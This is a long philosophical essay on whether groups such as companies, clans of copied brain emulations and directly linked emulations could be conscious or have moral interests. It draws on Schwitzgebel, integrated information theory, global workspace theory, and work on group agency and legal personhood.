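Bandwidth matters mainly because of what it makes possible. Two strangers in a cinema receive nearly the same sensory information, and nobody thinks their minds have merged. Ada's brain could not use even a recording of everything in Bea's brain unless it had learned how. Bits per second are also the wrong unit for emulations, because the same cable carries more bits per thought when the emulations run more slowly. Two emulations running at a millionth of human speed could exchange 39 million bits per second of their own time over a line that carries 39 bits per second, about the rate of speech.

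A link can give two minds shared access, so that Ada can use what Bea knows without asking for it. It can also give them joint control, so that they settle on one course of action. The Hogan twins seem to have a good deal of shared access, at least to sensations, and much less joint control. If Pinto is right about his patients, they have joint control without full shared access. Both cases are disputed, but they suggest that a group could have one without the other. It would be strange to count linked engineers as one mind if each still had to persuade the other before they could move a shared hand.

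Shared access would not guarantee agreement either. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism, then discover that one favours Lenin and the other Mao. They might want to separate again. But individual humans have many contradictory wishes, so a single mind can contain some conflict.

For a group to be one mind, the links between its members need not literally be as strong as those within each member, because even an ordinary brain doesn't meet that standard. Connections between the hemispheres are sparse compared with those inside them. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, and only about one in sixty sends an axon through the corpus callosum. Yet people with an intact corpus callosum have one focus of attention, and the patient with one remaining centimetre had far fewer of these axons. Sotala and Valpola's condition is more plausible. They require that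 each part be able to change the outcome in the others before they settle on one.

Testing whether there is one mind or two would be harder with copies than with split-brain patients. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking both hemispheres to choose one of four options at the same time, and reading each choice from a brain scan. Unrelated choices would be strong evidence of two minds. But fresh copies might choose alike even without a link between them. An abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society addresses a similar problem in split-brain patients. Researchers scanned the patients while they watched a film, to find out how far shared input can make disconnected hemispheres look connected. With emulations, an operator could use Doubrovinski's test by showing the film to Ada alone and seeing what changed in Bea.

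## Could a superorganism have experiences of its own?

Suppose an operator shows a film to Ada alone and finds that Bea's brain responds as though Bea had watched it too. The two brains clearly work closely together, but the operator still wouldn't know how many streams of experience there were, or whether there were any. Similarly, a group can be a well-adapted organism and a rational agent without being a group subject, meaning a group that has conscious experiences beyond those of its members.

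### From rabbits to the United States

The philosopher Schwitzgebel makes the most detailed case for group consciousness in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014). He starts from materialism, the view that people are conscious because the matter in them has the right organisation. Most materialists think that rabbits are conscious, since rabbit brains are a lot like ours. Schwitzgebel argues that they should also count aliens as conscious if the aliens behaved much as we do, even if their bodies worked quite differently. He describes two such species.

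A hypothetical supersquid has a thousand tentacles, which contain most of its brain and communicate by light signals. It can detach these limbs and send them roving across the sea while they keep signaling, so its thinking stays as integrated as before. It would be strange to say that it lost consciousness when its limbs detached. If it didn't, then a conscious being can have physically separate parts.

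Antheads are hypothetical creatures that look like woolly mammoths and think roughly ten times more slowly than people. They hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare. Instead of neurons, their heads and humps contain ten million insects, each with its own senses and nervous system. No single insect knows who Shakespeare was. If antheads are conscious, a conscious being can be made of many separate animals.

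A group should not have to be clever to be conscious, since rabbits are conscious without being clever. Schwitzgebel imagines "squidbits", which have detachable limbs like supersquids but are only as intelligent as rabbits. He argues that the United States has everything that seems to matter in these cases. It pursues goals and responds to threats. Its army moves around mountains, its Census Bureau counts its people, and its State Department announces its positions to other countries.

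He also compares quantities of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and each of their eyes has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If we count one eye per person, and treat 1/300 of this stimulation as information from other people, we get the same number:

(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) / 300 = 10¹⁴

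This way of counting is generous because it includes light from surroundings that people have shaped, so a commuter staring at a painted wall is receiving information from the painter. Schwitzgebel accepts that attention filters out nearly all of this, but thinks something similar happens between neurons. He also doesn't believe that quantity is enough for consciousness. In his view, a huge download would not be conscious, because the information also has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour.

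Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that if materialism is true, the United States probably has its own stream of experience. He is not sure whether he has given a reason to believe this or has only challenged materialists to find a plausible criterion for consciousness that includes rabbits and aliens but excludes nations.

### Is a nation enough like a rabbit?

Some philosophers think consciousness requires language, so they reject the premise that rabbits are conscious. They would also have to deny that human infants are conscious, and they might still have to count the United States as conscious, because it issues threats and declarations.

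Other critics can accept that rabbits and strange aliens are conscious but deny that a nation resembles them in the right way. Andy Clark has argued that human consciousness depends on fast, synchronised activity among neurons, which people in different cities can't match. Schwitzgebel replies that requiring this for all consciousness would exclude planet-sized aliens whose internal signals took hours to travel, however much they behaved like us.

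Fred Dretske objected that a nation's representations depend on the conscious states of people, much as a column of mercury represents temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. But the nation, unlike the thermometer, contains the people its representations depend on. Daniel Dennett thought that calling the United States conscious was more misleading than false, because its organisation is so unlike ours. Schwitzgebel agrees that we should not assume a nation's anger feels anything like a person's.

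Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only a little from how they interact. If an anthead contained two intelligent creatures in constant conversation instead of ten million insects, we would probably say it held two subjects and no third. Schwitzgebel replies that much of a rabbit's ability to spot a snake also comes from one subsystem, which passes its result to the rest of the animal. He adds that 300 million people exchange far more information than two creatures in conversation do.

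The second reply gives much less support to the idea that a copy clan has experiences of its own. If 1,000 copies of an engineer each design part of a reactor and send one another reports, most of the clan's skill is the skill of the original engineer. Although the clan in case B has more members than the two-seat anthead, it seems more like that anthead than like one full of insects.

### The nation of China

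In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block used a similar example to argue against functionalism. Suppose the people of China communicate by radio, each doing the work of a neuron, so that their network has the same functional organisation as a human brain. Functionalism implies that this network has a mind, but Block thought it absurd to call it conscious. John Searle made a similar point about a system of beer cans, wire and windmills. Both concluded that consciousness requires something like human biology, not just the right functional organisation.

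Schwitzgebel asks what "something like" includes. If common sense is our reason for excluding beer cans, it would also have us include Martians who talked and acted as we do, whatever they had inside. So Block and Searle need to say which feature of neurons matters. Schwitzgebel thinks the best available answers, such as complex information processing and self-monitoring, apply to nations too.

Intuitions about groups may also be unreliable. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) cites a study in which people were much less willing to say that groups had conscious feelings than that they had intentions. But he mentions evidence from Bryce Huebner and colleagues that this reaction varies between cultures. Huebner adds that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bone could be conscious.

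Block's example is particularly awkward for people who expect brain emulations to be conscious. The nation he describes is a brain emulation that runs on people, and a functionalist who thinks emulations on computers would be conscious has no obvious reason to deny that this one would be. But accepting this would not commit anyone to thinking that a company or copy clan is conscious, since neither is organised like a brain.

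### Conscious beings inside conscious beings

Anti-nesting principles deny that a conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. A functionalist could use one to deny that Block's nation is conscious, since its parts are people. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam stipulated that no organism capable of feeling pain has parts that can separately feel pain. He wanted to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single being, but he didn't explain why that would be absurd.

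Block found a counter-example to Putnam's principle. Suppose tiny conscious organisms enter your brain and take over the work of your neurons, each responding exactly as the neuron it replaced would have. The principle implies that you can no longer feel pain, even though you still behave and talk about your experiences just as you did before.

François Kammerer proposed a more careful principle in 2015. He denies that a group is conscious, even if its organisation would normally be enough for consciousness, when some members can do their jobs only by having conscious thoughts about the group and the group would lose that organisation without any such members. For example, a car with a driver avoids obstacles only because the driver is thinking about where the car is going, so we don't need to suppose that the car and driver together form a second subject. An insect in an anthead doesn't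 have to think about the anthead, and the organisms in your brain don't have to think about you, so Kammerer can allow consciousness in both cases.

*Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel 2016) makes three objections. The first is that Kammerer's principle leaves room for other group subjects, whose members do not need to think about the group. The principle may not even exclude the United States, because people who think of the United States may have in mind its government or territory rather than what Schwitzgebel means, which has people as parts.

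His second objection is about a man, Leo, who manages video feeds from a deep-sea trench for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday, he learns that it exists, but his work doesn't depend on knowing this. On Wednesday, he is depressed and carries on only because he feels obliged to the group. On Thursday, he feels better and no longer needs that reason. The feeds are the same throughout, but if Leo's thought about the group was "required" on Wednesday, the group could not see the trench that day. Kammerer could reply that the thought was never required, because Leo managed without it on Monday. But a standard that strict might make the principle almost impossible to apply.

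Schwitzgebel's third objection is that Kammerer's principle lacks independent support. Kammerer argues that we should not attribute consciousness to something if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour, because we should prefer simpler explanations. If this is a general rule, it is hard to see why the behaviour of a person's cells doesn't make her own consciousness redundant too. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. For example, we can say that an army landed on a particular beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital, whereas describing every soldier's motives would take much longer.

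Under Kammerer's principle, oddly, the devotion of a clan's members could prevent the clan from being conscious if it depends on their sacrifices. A copy who accepts deletion for the sake of her clan has to think about the clan. If the copies died only for the reactor and never thought about the clan, the principle might not rule out its being conscious.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory gives a less ad hoc reason to reject nesting. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start from features they think every experience has, such as unity. Seeing the word HONEYMOON, for example, is not the same as seeing HONEY on the left and MOON on the right. They infer that a conscious system must also be unified, with every part affecting the rest and being affected by it. In their theory, the amount of consciousness in a system depends on Φ (phi), which measures how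 much would be lost by splitting the system where the split does least damage.

The theory could explain why people who lose most of the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, do not report becoming less conscious. The cerebellum seems to be organised in a way that integrates much less information than the cortex does. Tononi and Koch also cite experiments in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse. The response is widespread and complex when people are awake, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays in one area or becomes much more uniform.

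The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a simplified version of Φ, which List uses. To calculate it, one divides a system into two sets, A and B, fixes the current state of A, sets B at random, and measures in bits how uncertain A's next state is. One then does the same with A and B exchanged, and adds the two results. Φ is this total for the division where the total is smallest relative to the size of the smaller set.

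Suppose four switches form two pairs, and at each step the switches in a pair copy each other. Setting either switch in a pair at random leaves the other's next state uncertain by 1 bit, so each pair has a Φ of 2 bits. But the pairs don't affect each other, so Φ for all four switches together is 0. If the same four connections instead form a ring, in which each switch copies the one before it, any division cuts at least two connections, so Φ for the whole ring is 2 bits. No smaller set of switches in the ring has a Φ above 1 bit when the others are held fixed.

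Under the theory's exclusion postulate, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. The paired switches would form two tiny subjects, and the ring would form one. A person's brain has a much higher Φ than any ordinary group she belongs to, so the group has no experience of its own.

Tononi and Koch derive this postulate from the claim that every experience is definite, containing no more and no less than it does. They add that treating two overlapping systems as both conscious would count the same causes twice. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019) objects that an experience could be definite even if a mechanism contributed to more than one set of integrated information. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, makes the related point that a group's experience could be definite and still differ from the equally definite experiences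 of its members.

Schwitzgebel also thinks that the postulate has consequences as strange as the ones it avoids. It implies that if an election had enough ballot measures, organised in the right way, for the electorate to integrate more information than a human brain, every voter would lose consciousness without behaving any differently. A single mail-in ballot could be enough to push the electorate past that threshold. An ordinary election would not have this effect, because the count does not affect the votes, and a system with no feedback has a Φ of zero.

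But the linked emulations in case C could work as Schwitzgebel imagines. As the operators add connections, Φ for the group might eventually exceed Φ for any one brain. One subject would then replace the 1,000, perhaps because of a single extra link. Tononi and Koch would probably accept this, since they predict an equally sudden change in a brain whose hemispheres are gradually disconnected.

However, they also think ordinary digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain, because Φ depends on how the machine's physical parts affect each other. If that is right, linking emulations on such computers would not create a group subject, and the emulations would hardly be subjects either. A merged mind would need hardware whose physical connections resembled those of a brain.

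### Do today's groups integrate enough information?

List thinks that groups can be agents without being conscious. A university can be aware of something in the sense that it has recorded the information, can report it and acts on it. It can even "sleep" during vacations and wake for an emergency. But none of this shows that being a university feels like anything.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in group agents. Large organisations usually consist of fairly self-contained units, so we can divide them without losing much, as with the pairs of switches. Central decision-making bodies are also robust. If one member of a board of directors started voting at random, the others could mostly carry on. And most of the information processing happens inside individual people, which is similar to Chalmers's point. List therefore expects a typical group agent to have a far lower Φ than a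 rat or a mouse, though he allows that a "science-fiction" group might have a much higher one.

List's argument assumes that a high level of consciousness requires a high Φ, but not that a high Φ is enough for consciousness. It doesn't need the exclusion postulate either. List can therefore accept Aaronson's example of a system that does mechanical number-crunching and has a very high Φ, although it seems absurd to call it conscious.

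Kramer replies that some groups are much more interdependent than a company. If one player in a doubles tennis match began moving at random, their partner would have to cover the whole court. Soldiers in a platoon constantly tell one another about their supplies and the enemy. Long-term couples rely on each other to remember things. Kramer thinks we should ask how well a group integrates the information that matters for its task.

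These examples show that List's reasons don't apply equally to every group. But Φ covers all the ways a system's parts affect one another, not just those that matter for winning a match. Even very good doubles partners affect each other through a few sights and sounds, while billions of neurons interact in each of their heads.

Case B has the same weakness. If all 1,000 copies talked at once, their speech would carry about 39,000 bits per second. Even the low estimate for a single corpus callosum is about 5,000 times greater. Such a large gap makes it unlikely that the clan is nearly as integrated as one brain, although bandwidth is not the same as Φ. The copies' similarity would not make the clan more integrated, because Φ, like Doubrovinski's test, depends on how much a change in one member alters the others.

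### Could members' experiences become parts of one experience?

However rich the links in case C were, we would still have to explain how separate points of view could combine into one. Philosophers call this the combination problem. It first arose for panpsychists, who think that very simple physical things have experiences and so have to explain how these add up to ours.

Kramer describes an argument by Sam Coleman that points of view cannot combine. In the example, one subject sees only red and another sees only blue. Seeing red and nothing else is part of what the first subject's experience is like. A larger subject that saw both colours would have neither subject's experience. It would have a new point of view, and the original two would not be parts of it.

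The philosopher Luke Roelofs, who defends the possibility of composite minds in *Combining Minds* (2019), rejects the assumption that an experience can belong to only one subject. In the reply that Kramer quotes, Roelofs accepts that no subject could see both "only red" and "only blue", but argues that once the two subjects are connected, neither has to keep experiencing its colour as the only one. Each experience can affect the other, so that red is experienced alongside blue, and the parts and the whole can share the resulting experience.

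If this is right, Ada could have an experience that is also part of the group's, and she wouldn't have to disappear for the group to have it. The Hogan twins may be a real example of sharing, if both girls taste the ketchup. But we can't tell from their reports whether they share one experience or have two similar ones.

Roelofs's reply removes one reason to think group subjects are impossible, but it doesn't show that any exist. Colleagues in the company exchange descriptions of what they see, which is very different from combining their visual experiences into one view. Kramer suggests that an ordinary group's experience would be intermittent and limited to its tasks. A platoon might have something like sight and hearing but no sense of touch, and a corporation would be unconscious outside working hours.

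### What a global workspace would require

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which implies that a system is conscious when it has a central workspace that makes information available to its many specialised processes. In a brain, these processes work in parallel, most of them unconsciously, and a few pieces of information enter the workspace at a time. For example, once the sight of a snake enters the workspace, it can affect what you say, where you step and what you remember.

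A group would need an exchange that did the same job by selecting a few items from everything its members knew, making them available throughout the group, and letting the members' responses affect what was selected next. A newsletter sent to all staff would not be enough if most of them ignored it. A small team working on an emergency or a honeybee swarm settling on a nest might come closer than a large company. In case C, a shared focus of attention could meet the requirement directly if the links let every brain use whatever the group was attending to.

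List accepts that workspace theory allows for conscious groups, but he doubts that it explains experience. The theory explains how information becomes available for speech and action but, as Chalmers has pointed out, not why having that information available should feel like anything. List therefore thinks a group could meet the theory's conditions and still be aware only in the functional sense.

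### How far can we trust these theories?

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) directly tested the two theories in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of each theory designed the test with neutral researchers, and they all agreed in advance which results would count against which theory. The neutral researchers showed 256 people images of faces, objects, letters and made-up characters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

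Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would represent an image for as long as the person saw it and stay synchronised throughout. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when an image appeared and another when it vanished.

The results were mixed. A computer could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, for roughly as long as the image was visible. But the sustained synchronisation did not appear. The computer could also do this using signals from prefrontal electrodes, but only briefly and with about 70% accuracy, and it could not identify from them which way a face was turned. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. One measure did show brief connections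 between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas at about the time workspace theory predicted.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

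These results provide little evidence about groups. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about which parts of the brain support consciousness. They explain that the general claims about integrated information and global broadcasting are hard to test directly, and that a theorist could revise the claims about brain areas and keep the rest. A company has no prefrontal cortex, so only the general claims apply to it. Neither theory is yet reliable enough for us to judge whether a group is conscious.

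### The three cases

The table shows what each view implies if it is correct.

| View | A: company | B: copy clan | C: linked emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel's argument | Possible, but a weaker case than a nation | Much the same as the company | Probably, if the links support coordinated behaviour |
| Chalmers's suggestion | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if the group's abilities come mainly from the links |
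| Block's biological requirement | No | No, and the members may not be conscious either | Same as the clan |
| Putnam's stipulation, extended to all experience | No | No, if the members are conscious | Only if the members are no longer separately conscious |
| Kammerer's principle | No, if the company depends on staff who think about it | No, if the clan depends on members who think about it | Possible, if nobody has to think about the group |
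| Integrated information theory, with exclusion | No | No | Hardly at all on ordinary computers; on brain-like hardware, one subject could replace the members |
| List's argument, without exclusion | Very little, if any | Very little, if any | Possibly more, if the hardware is suitable |
| Roelofs on combination | Not impossible, but the members' experiences are barely connected | Much the same as the company | Possible, and the members could remain subjects |
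| Global workspace theory | Only with a suitable central exchange | Only with a suitable central exchange | Yes, if the members share a focus of attention |

On any of these views, a clan of 1,000 copies of one engineer is no more likely to be a subject than an ordinary company is, even if the copies have been persuaded to die for one another. Connections between the minds matter much more, but their effect on the members is disputed. A merged group of 1,000 could contain one subject if the exclusion postulate is true, or 1,001 if Roelofs is right, which would make a large difference to how we count their moral claims.

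## Could a superorganism have interests without experiences?

A copy clan may well be an agent that feels nothing. Whether anything could go well or badly for such a clan depends on what gives a being interests. Under several theories, a being can have interests without feelings. But if a clan has interests under these theories, it is hard to explain why a chess club, or even a thermostat, does not.

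### The end of the reactor clan

Suppose the clan in case B has spent ten years designing a reactor. Its procedures for settling disagreements still commit it to the project, although every copy has privately lost interest in reactors. The clan is still a superorganism, because each copy would accept deletion if the clan decided that the project required it. The operators then dissolve the clan without deleting anyone. Every copy joins another team, where she likes the work at least as much, and none of them misses the old project. Nobody ever finishes the reactor, and nobody outside the clan needed it.

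The copies had privately lost interest in the reactor, so the clan's goal was no longer theirs. If they had still wanted it, a philosopher who thinks a good life consists in fulfilled desires could say that the dissolution was bad for them, however content they were afterwards. Since they didn't, if the dissolution was bad for anyone, it was bad for the clan.

### Experience as a condition

The most common view is that only beings with experiences have interests. The philosopher Kendy Hess says the same about rights, although she believes that companies have moral duties. Collins quotes her in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* as saying that people have rights because they are vulnerable to painful and pleasant experiences. She thinks that if nobody could feel hunger or humiliation, it wouldn't really matter whether anyone respected people's property or listened to them.

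Someone can accept this view without believing that pleasure is the only good thing in life. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, are attracted to theories on which friendships, knowledge and projects can also improve a person's life, but only if the person endorses having them. If endorsing something means feeling positively about it, a company that feels nothing could complete its projects without benefiting.

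On this view, the clan, like a chess club or a thermostat, had no interests, so it lost nothing when the operators dissolved it. But on the same view, a being that reasons and pleads for its life without feeling anything has no interests either. If Tononi and Koch are right that ordinary computers would experience next to nothing, even while simulating a brain, the 1,000 copies would hardly have interests. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must either doubt Tononi and Koch's theory or find another basis for interests.

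In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions just like a person but has no experiences. *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper on the moral standing of companies, takes the more extreme position that a state is mental only if its owner could experience it, and that companies therefore merely mimic having beliefs and desires. If that is right, the clan never wanted a reactor. Functionalists would reject the premise, since they define a desire by what it does.

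### Desires

According to desire theories of welfare, a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants. If a desire is simply a state that leads its owner to bring something about, the clan wanted the reactor, and the operators frustrated the desire it had organised everything else around. That would make the dissolution very bad for the clan, but because the project failed, not necessarily because the clan ceased to exist. If the operators had waited until the reactor worked before dissolving the clan, it would have got what it wanted, unless it also wanted to continue.

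The difficulty is that very simple systems can have desires in this sense. Collins notes that List and Pettit introduce their account of agency with a simple robot that rolls around a tabletop setting cylinders upright. If the robot wants the cylinders upright, we make its life go worse by knocking one over. A thermostat might similarly want the room at 20 degrees.

A desire theorist could reply that something has real desires only if it has many of them and can weigh them against one another and revise them. This excludes the thermostat and probably the robot, but not a chess club whose committee has to choose between buying new clocks and entering the county league. The theorist could accept that the club has a small interest in winning the league, or could require desires to be felt. But the second option would make interests depend on experience again, which the desire theory was supposed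 to avoid.

*Zombies Incorporated* tests the desire view with a wage dispute. A country's president must decide whether workers get a 5% rise or their employers keep the money to invest. Her advisers tell her that both choices would satisfy desires equally and that nothing else important depends on the decision. The paper treats it as obvious that the workers' desires matter more. Most people would probably agree, but this shows only that a company's desires count for less than a person's, not that they count for nothing. The dissolution case is a better test of that, because no member's desires conflict with the clan's strongly enough to outweigh a loss to the clan.

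### Rational agency

Immanuel Kant held that beings who can govern themselves by rational principles have a dignity that forbids us to treat them merely as means. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that companies can be moral agents of the kind Kant described without being conscious. She considers three increasingly demanding accounts of what this takes, and thinks companies can meet all of them. On the first, an agent must act on principles that everyone could follow and treat humanity as an end in itself. On the second, it must also give itself these principles and act out of respect for the moral law. On the third, it must also have any insights from empathy that moral agency requires.

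For example, suppose the clan finds a crack in a reactor vessel. It might decide to report the crack because it could not accept a rule that let every builder hide faults, and then keep to that decision even when hiding the crack would be cheaper. The clan would need a procedure that made it act on this principle, but Hess does not think the clan itself would need to feel anything.

Her aim is to show that companies have duties. In an earlier paper, *If You Tickle Us* (2013), Hess opposed an argument that duties would bring too much with them. The argument runs as follows:

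1. If corporations are moral agents, they are persons.
2. If they are persons, they are entitled to significant rights and protections of the kind people have.
3. That is absurd.
4. So corporations are not moral agents.

Hess rejects the first step. Sepinwall (2015), in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*, explains that people care about the dispute because they worry that we can't blame corporations for what they do unless corporations are moral agents, and that if they are, we will have to recognise their rights. Hess's position would allow us to blame corporations without granting them rights.

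That position is harder for a strict Kantian to hold, since Kant thought that the capacity to act on moral principles is what gives a being dignity. Lovett and Riedener make a similar objection to any theory that bases all moral claims on agency. If breaking a promise to a company is wrong because that impairs its agency, ending the company should be at least as wrong, because that destroys its agency. Companies would then have a weighty right to life. Collins observes that philosophers have usually treated this as a reason to reject Kant's view of rights rather than a reason to give groups rights.

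On the agency view, the operators destroyed a rational agent against its own settled decision. Lovett and Riedener give the similar example of a private equity firm that closes a company to sell off its parts, and so treats the company as a mere means. If the clan had used its usual procedure to decide to disband, there would be much less to object to.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes this view as basing moral standing on sophisticated rational capacities, such as thinking abstractly about our duties to one another. That excludes thermostats, but it may not exclude chess clubs. A club's committee can debate whether fairness requires it to expel a member who cheated, and it can bind the club to the answer. List and Pettit expect groups to form moral judgments in this way, by letting members put moral questions on the agenda. However, Fourie's 2026 typology classes the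 moral agency of corporations and similar bodies as contested, even though their legal agency is well established.

### A good of one's own

An oak has no experiences or desires, but drought is bad for it. Biocentric ethics, the view that all living things matter morally, starts from facts like this. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every organism is a "teleological centre of life", whose activities are directed towards its own survival and flourishing. He thought an organism's good deserves our consideration whether or not it can feel. Lovett and Riedener accept that the bank Goldman Sachs has interests in the sense that plants have an interest in good lighting, but they deny that such interests give rise to moral claims.

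A biocentrist who agreed with Wheeler that an ant colony is literally an organism could say that destroying the colony harms it as well as the ants. A copy clan is a less clear case. Taylor excluded machines because their makers give them their purposes. That reasoning excludes thermostats and most chess clubs, and probably also a clan that someone founded to design a reactor.

The answer might change if clans competed for many generations, as Shulman expects. A later clan could then have features that nobody chose and that existed only because they had helped earlier clans last. It would be more like an oak, and dissolving it would be bad for it even if it had already finished its reactor. A desire theorist might see no loss in that case. But Taylor explained the good of a population through the average good of its organisms. On his version, there would be little to regret, because the copies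 would be content after the dissolution.

### Promises to a university

These theories tend to give organisations either all the claims that people have or none of them. Lovett and Riedener point out that our ordinary judgments fall in between. If someone signs a contract with the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then does nothing, she seems to wrong the university. A lawyer who grew up happily in an orphanage seems to owe the orphanage help when it runs short of money. But hardly anybody thinks that the judges who broke up Standard Oil in 1911 violated its right to life.

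Lovett and Riedener argue that the idea that we really owe these things to the members doesn't fit how the obligations work. The staff who raised the lawyer may all have left, yet she still seems to owe the orphanage. They may only have done their jobs, which on the usual view doesn't create a debt of gratitude. And if she sent each of them flowers, she would still not have done all that she should for the orphanage.

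Lovett and Riedener's own explanation, the Group Interest View, is that we owe organisations nothing, but that people have an interest in taking part in successful group agency. Running a good restaurant with friends, for example, is a different good from running one alone and seeing friends in the evening. They combine this view with a theory of moral claims. On this theory, a person has a claim on someone else to do something if it would improve her welfare, and if her interest in it is legitimate and strong enough to give the other person a duty. For that, her interest must be much stronger than the legitimate interests against it.

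Breaking a promise to Oxford makes the university less able to act successfully, which is bad for everyone who willingly takes part in its work. This explains why new staff gain a claim to have the promise kept when old staff leave, and why any compensation should go to the university. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, had an interest in keeping the company together, but its customers and competitors had stronger interests in breaking it up. Breaking up Nike for little reason would be wrong because no comparable interests outweigh those of the people who take part in it.

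On the Group Interest View, contentment would not by itself show that the copies in the dissolution case were unharmed, because a copy who left to work alone might be happy and still have lost something good. But the copies all joined other teams and no longer cared about the reactor, so the dissolution probably wronged nobody. Lovett and Riedener also say that group agency can be valuable in itself, as the Grand Canyon and the *Mona Lisa* are, because groups can do things too complex for any one person. So the dissolution may have destroyed something valuable, even though the loss was bad for no one.

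This is an attractive way to treat small clubs. A chess club has no claims of its own, but its members have modest ones, since a simple group is a less impressive agent than a large company. Lovett and Riedener compare a group of anime fans, if it is an agent at all, to a hummingbird. Thermostats have no members whose interests could count in this way.

The view is less secure when applied to superorganisms. Lovett and Riedener hold that people benefit from taking part in a group only if they do so willingly, and note that employees can usually leave. A copy might be unable to leave her clan but devoted to it because someone chose to copy an engineer with that disposition. If we doubt that she takes part willingly, it is unclear whether breaking a promise to the clan would wrong anyone.

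### Feelings in the group's name

Most philosophers who work on group agency believe that groups can be blameworthy but have no rights that rest on their own moral importance. Collins accepts that only beings with feelings have such rights, but argues that groups can have a few, because they can have feelings through their members.

Collins's example is a university that falls in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings may feel humiliated when she thinks about the result as a member of the university. Collins attributes this humiliation to the university if the lecturer feels it because of her role, within the role's limits, and while performing the role and adopting the university's point of view. The attitudes that make the feeling one of humiliation come from the university's norms and goals, but the lecturer is the one who provides the conscious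 experience. The lecturer's hunger at a long meeting would not count as the university's, because her role doesn't require her to be hungry.

Collins argues that the humiliation is bad for the lecturer only as a part of the university, so any right not to suffer it belongs to the university. She doesn't claim that the university has a stream of experience, and she agrees that there is only one feeling and one subject of experience here.

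That last step is doubtful. A goalkeeper who lets in an easy shot may be ashamed only because of her place in the team, but she is still the one who suffers. A feeling can depend on a role and still be bad for the person who has it. If so, we can explain why humiliating the university's staff is wrong without giving the university a right of its own.

Collins's theory could still make a difference to the dissolution case. A copy might be privately glad to leave and yet feel dismay on the clan's behalf as she chaired its last meeting. Collins could attribute that dismay to the clan. If none of the copies felt anything like this, her argument would give no reason to think the clan had suffered. Under her theory, a thermostat would have no feelings because it has no members to feel anything on its behalf, but a heavy defeat could humiliate a chess club.

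### Only individuals count

Normative individualism is the view that a group matters morally only because of what it does for individuals. List and Pettit hold a version of it. Collins reports that they think nothing is good unless it is good for human beings or other sentient individuals. They therefore disagree with Lovett and Riedener's comparison with the Grand Canyon, although both pairs deny that organisations have interests that matter morally. For a normative individualist, the dissolution case involves no loss.

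According to Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, List and Pettit think groups should have legal rights and responsibilities, but more limited rights than individuals have. One of their reasons for giving groups a lesser standing is that groups lack whatever makes human beings distinctively valuable, such as the right kind of sentience. They adopt this as a working assumption and do not argue for it at length.

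They also say that individuals create and organise groups, and that individuals, reasoning together, should make the case for or against equal rights. Collins replies that the second claim does not follow from the first. Parents create and organise their children, but this does not mean that only the parents' reasoning should decide the children's rights. The problem is worse for emulations, because operators would create and organise the members of a clan as well as the clan itself. If being someone's creation were enough to lower a being's standing, the members would have lower standing too. So the argument for normative individualism has to rest on sentience, or on something else that members have and groups lack.

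*Zombies Incorporated* supports giving companies a lower moral status than people by comparing two polluters. A man drives an extremely wasteful car and spreads misinformation about the climate, and a coal company does the same amount of damage. Shutting down the company seems fair, but killing the man would be far too harsh. The paper argues that we should be more confident of judgments like this than of any theory that gives companies the same moral standing as people.

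That judgment is reasonable for coal companies, but it may be less reliable for a superorganism with directly connected members, because nobody formed it with such a group in mind. If a group of that kind had experiences, though, a view that bases interests on experience would already protect it. The hard case is a group that is as well organised as a person but feels nothing. Every way found so far to give it interests of its own is either controversial or also raises the question of whether a well-run chess club has them.

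### Why companies are legal persons

In most countries a company can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, because the law treats it as a person. Fourie explains that legal personhood is a formal device that lets something hold rights and duties. It allows a supplier to sue one company for an unpaid bill instead of pursuing hundreds of shareholders, and an orphanage to keep its building when its trustees retire. These arrangements serve human purposes, and they would work just as well if nothing could be good or bad for the company.

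Courts have extended such rights without asking what companies are like. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), which Hess cites, the US Supreme Court said it did not want to hear argument on whether the Fourteenth Amendment applied to corporations, because the judges all thought it did. The amendment guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws. We can't infer from its application to a railway company whether the company had a life that could go better or worse.

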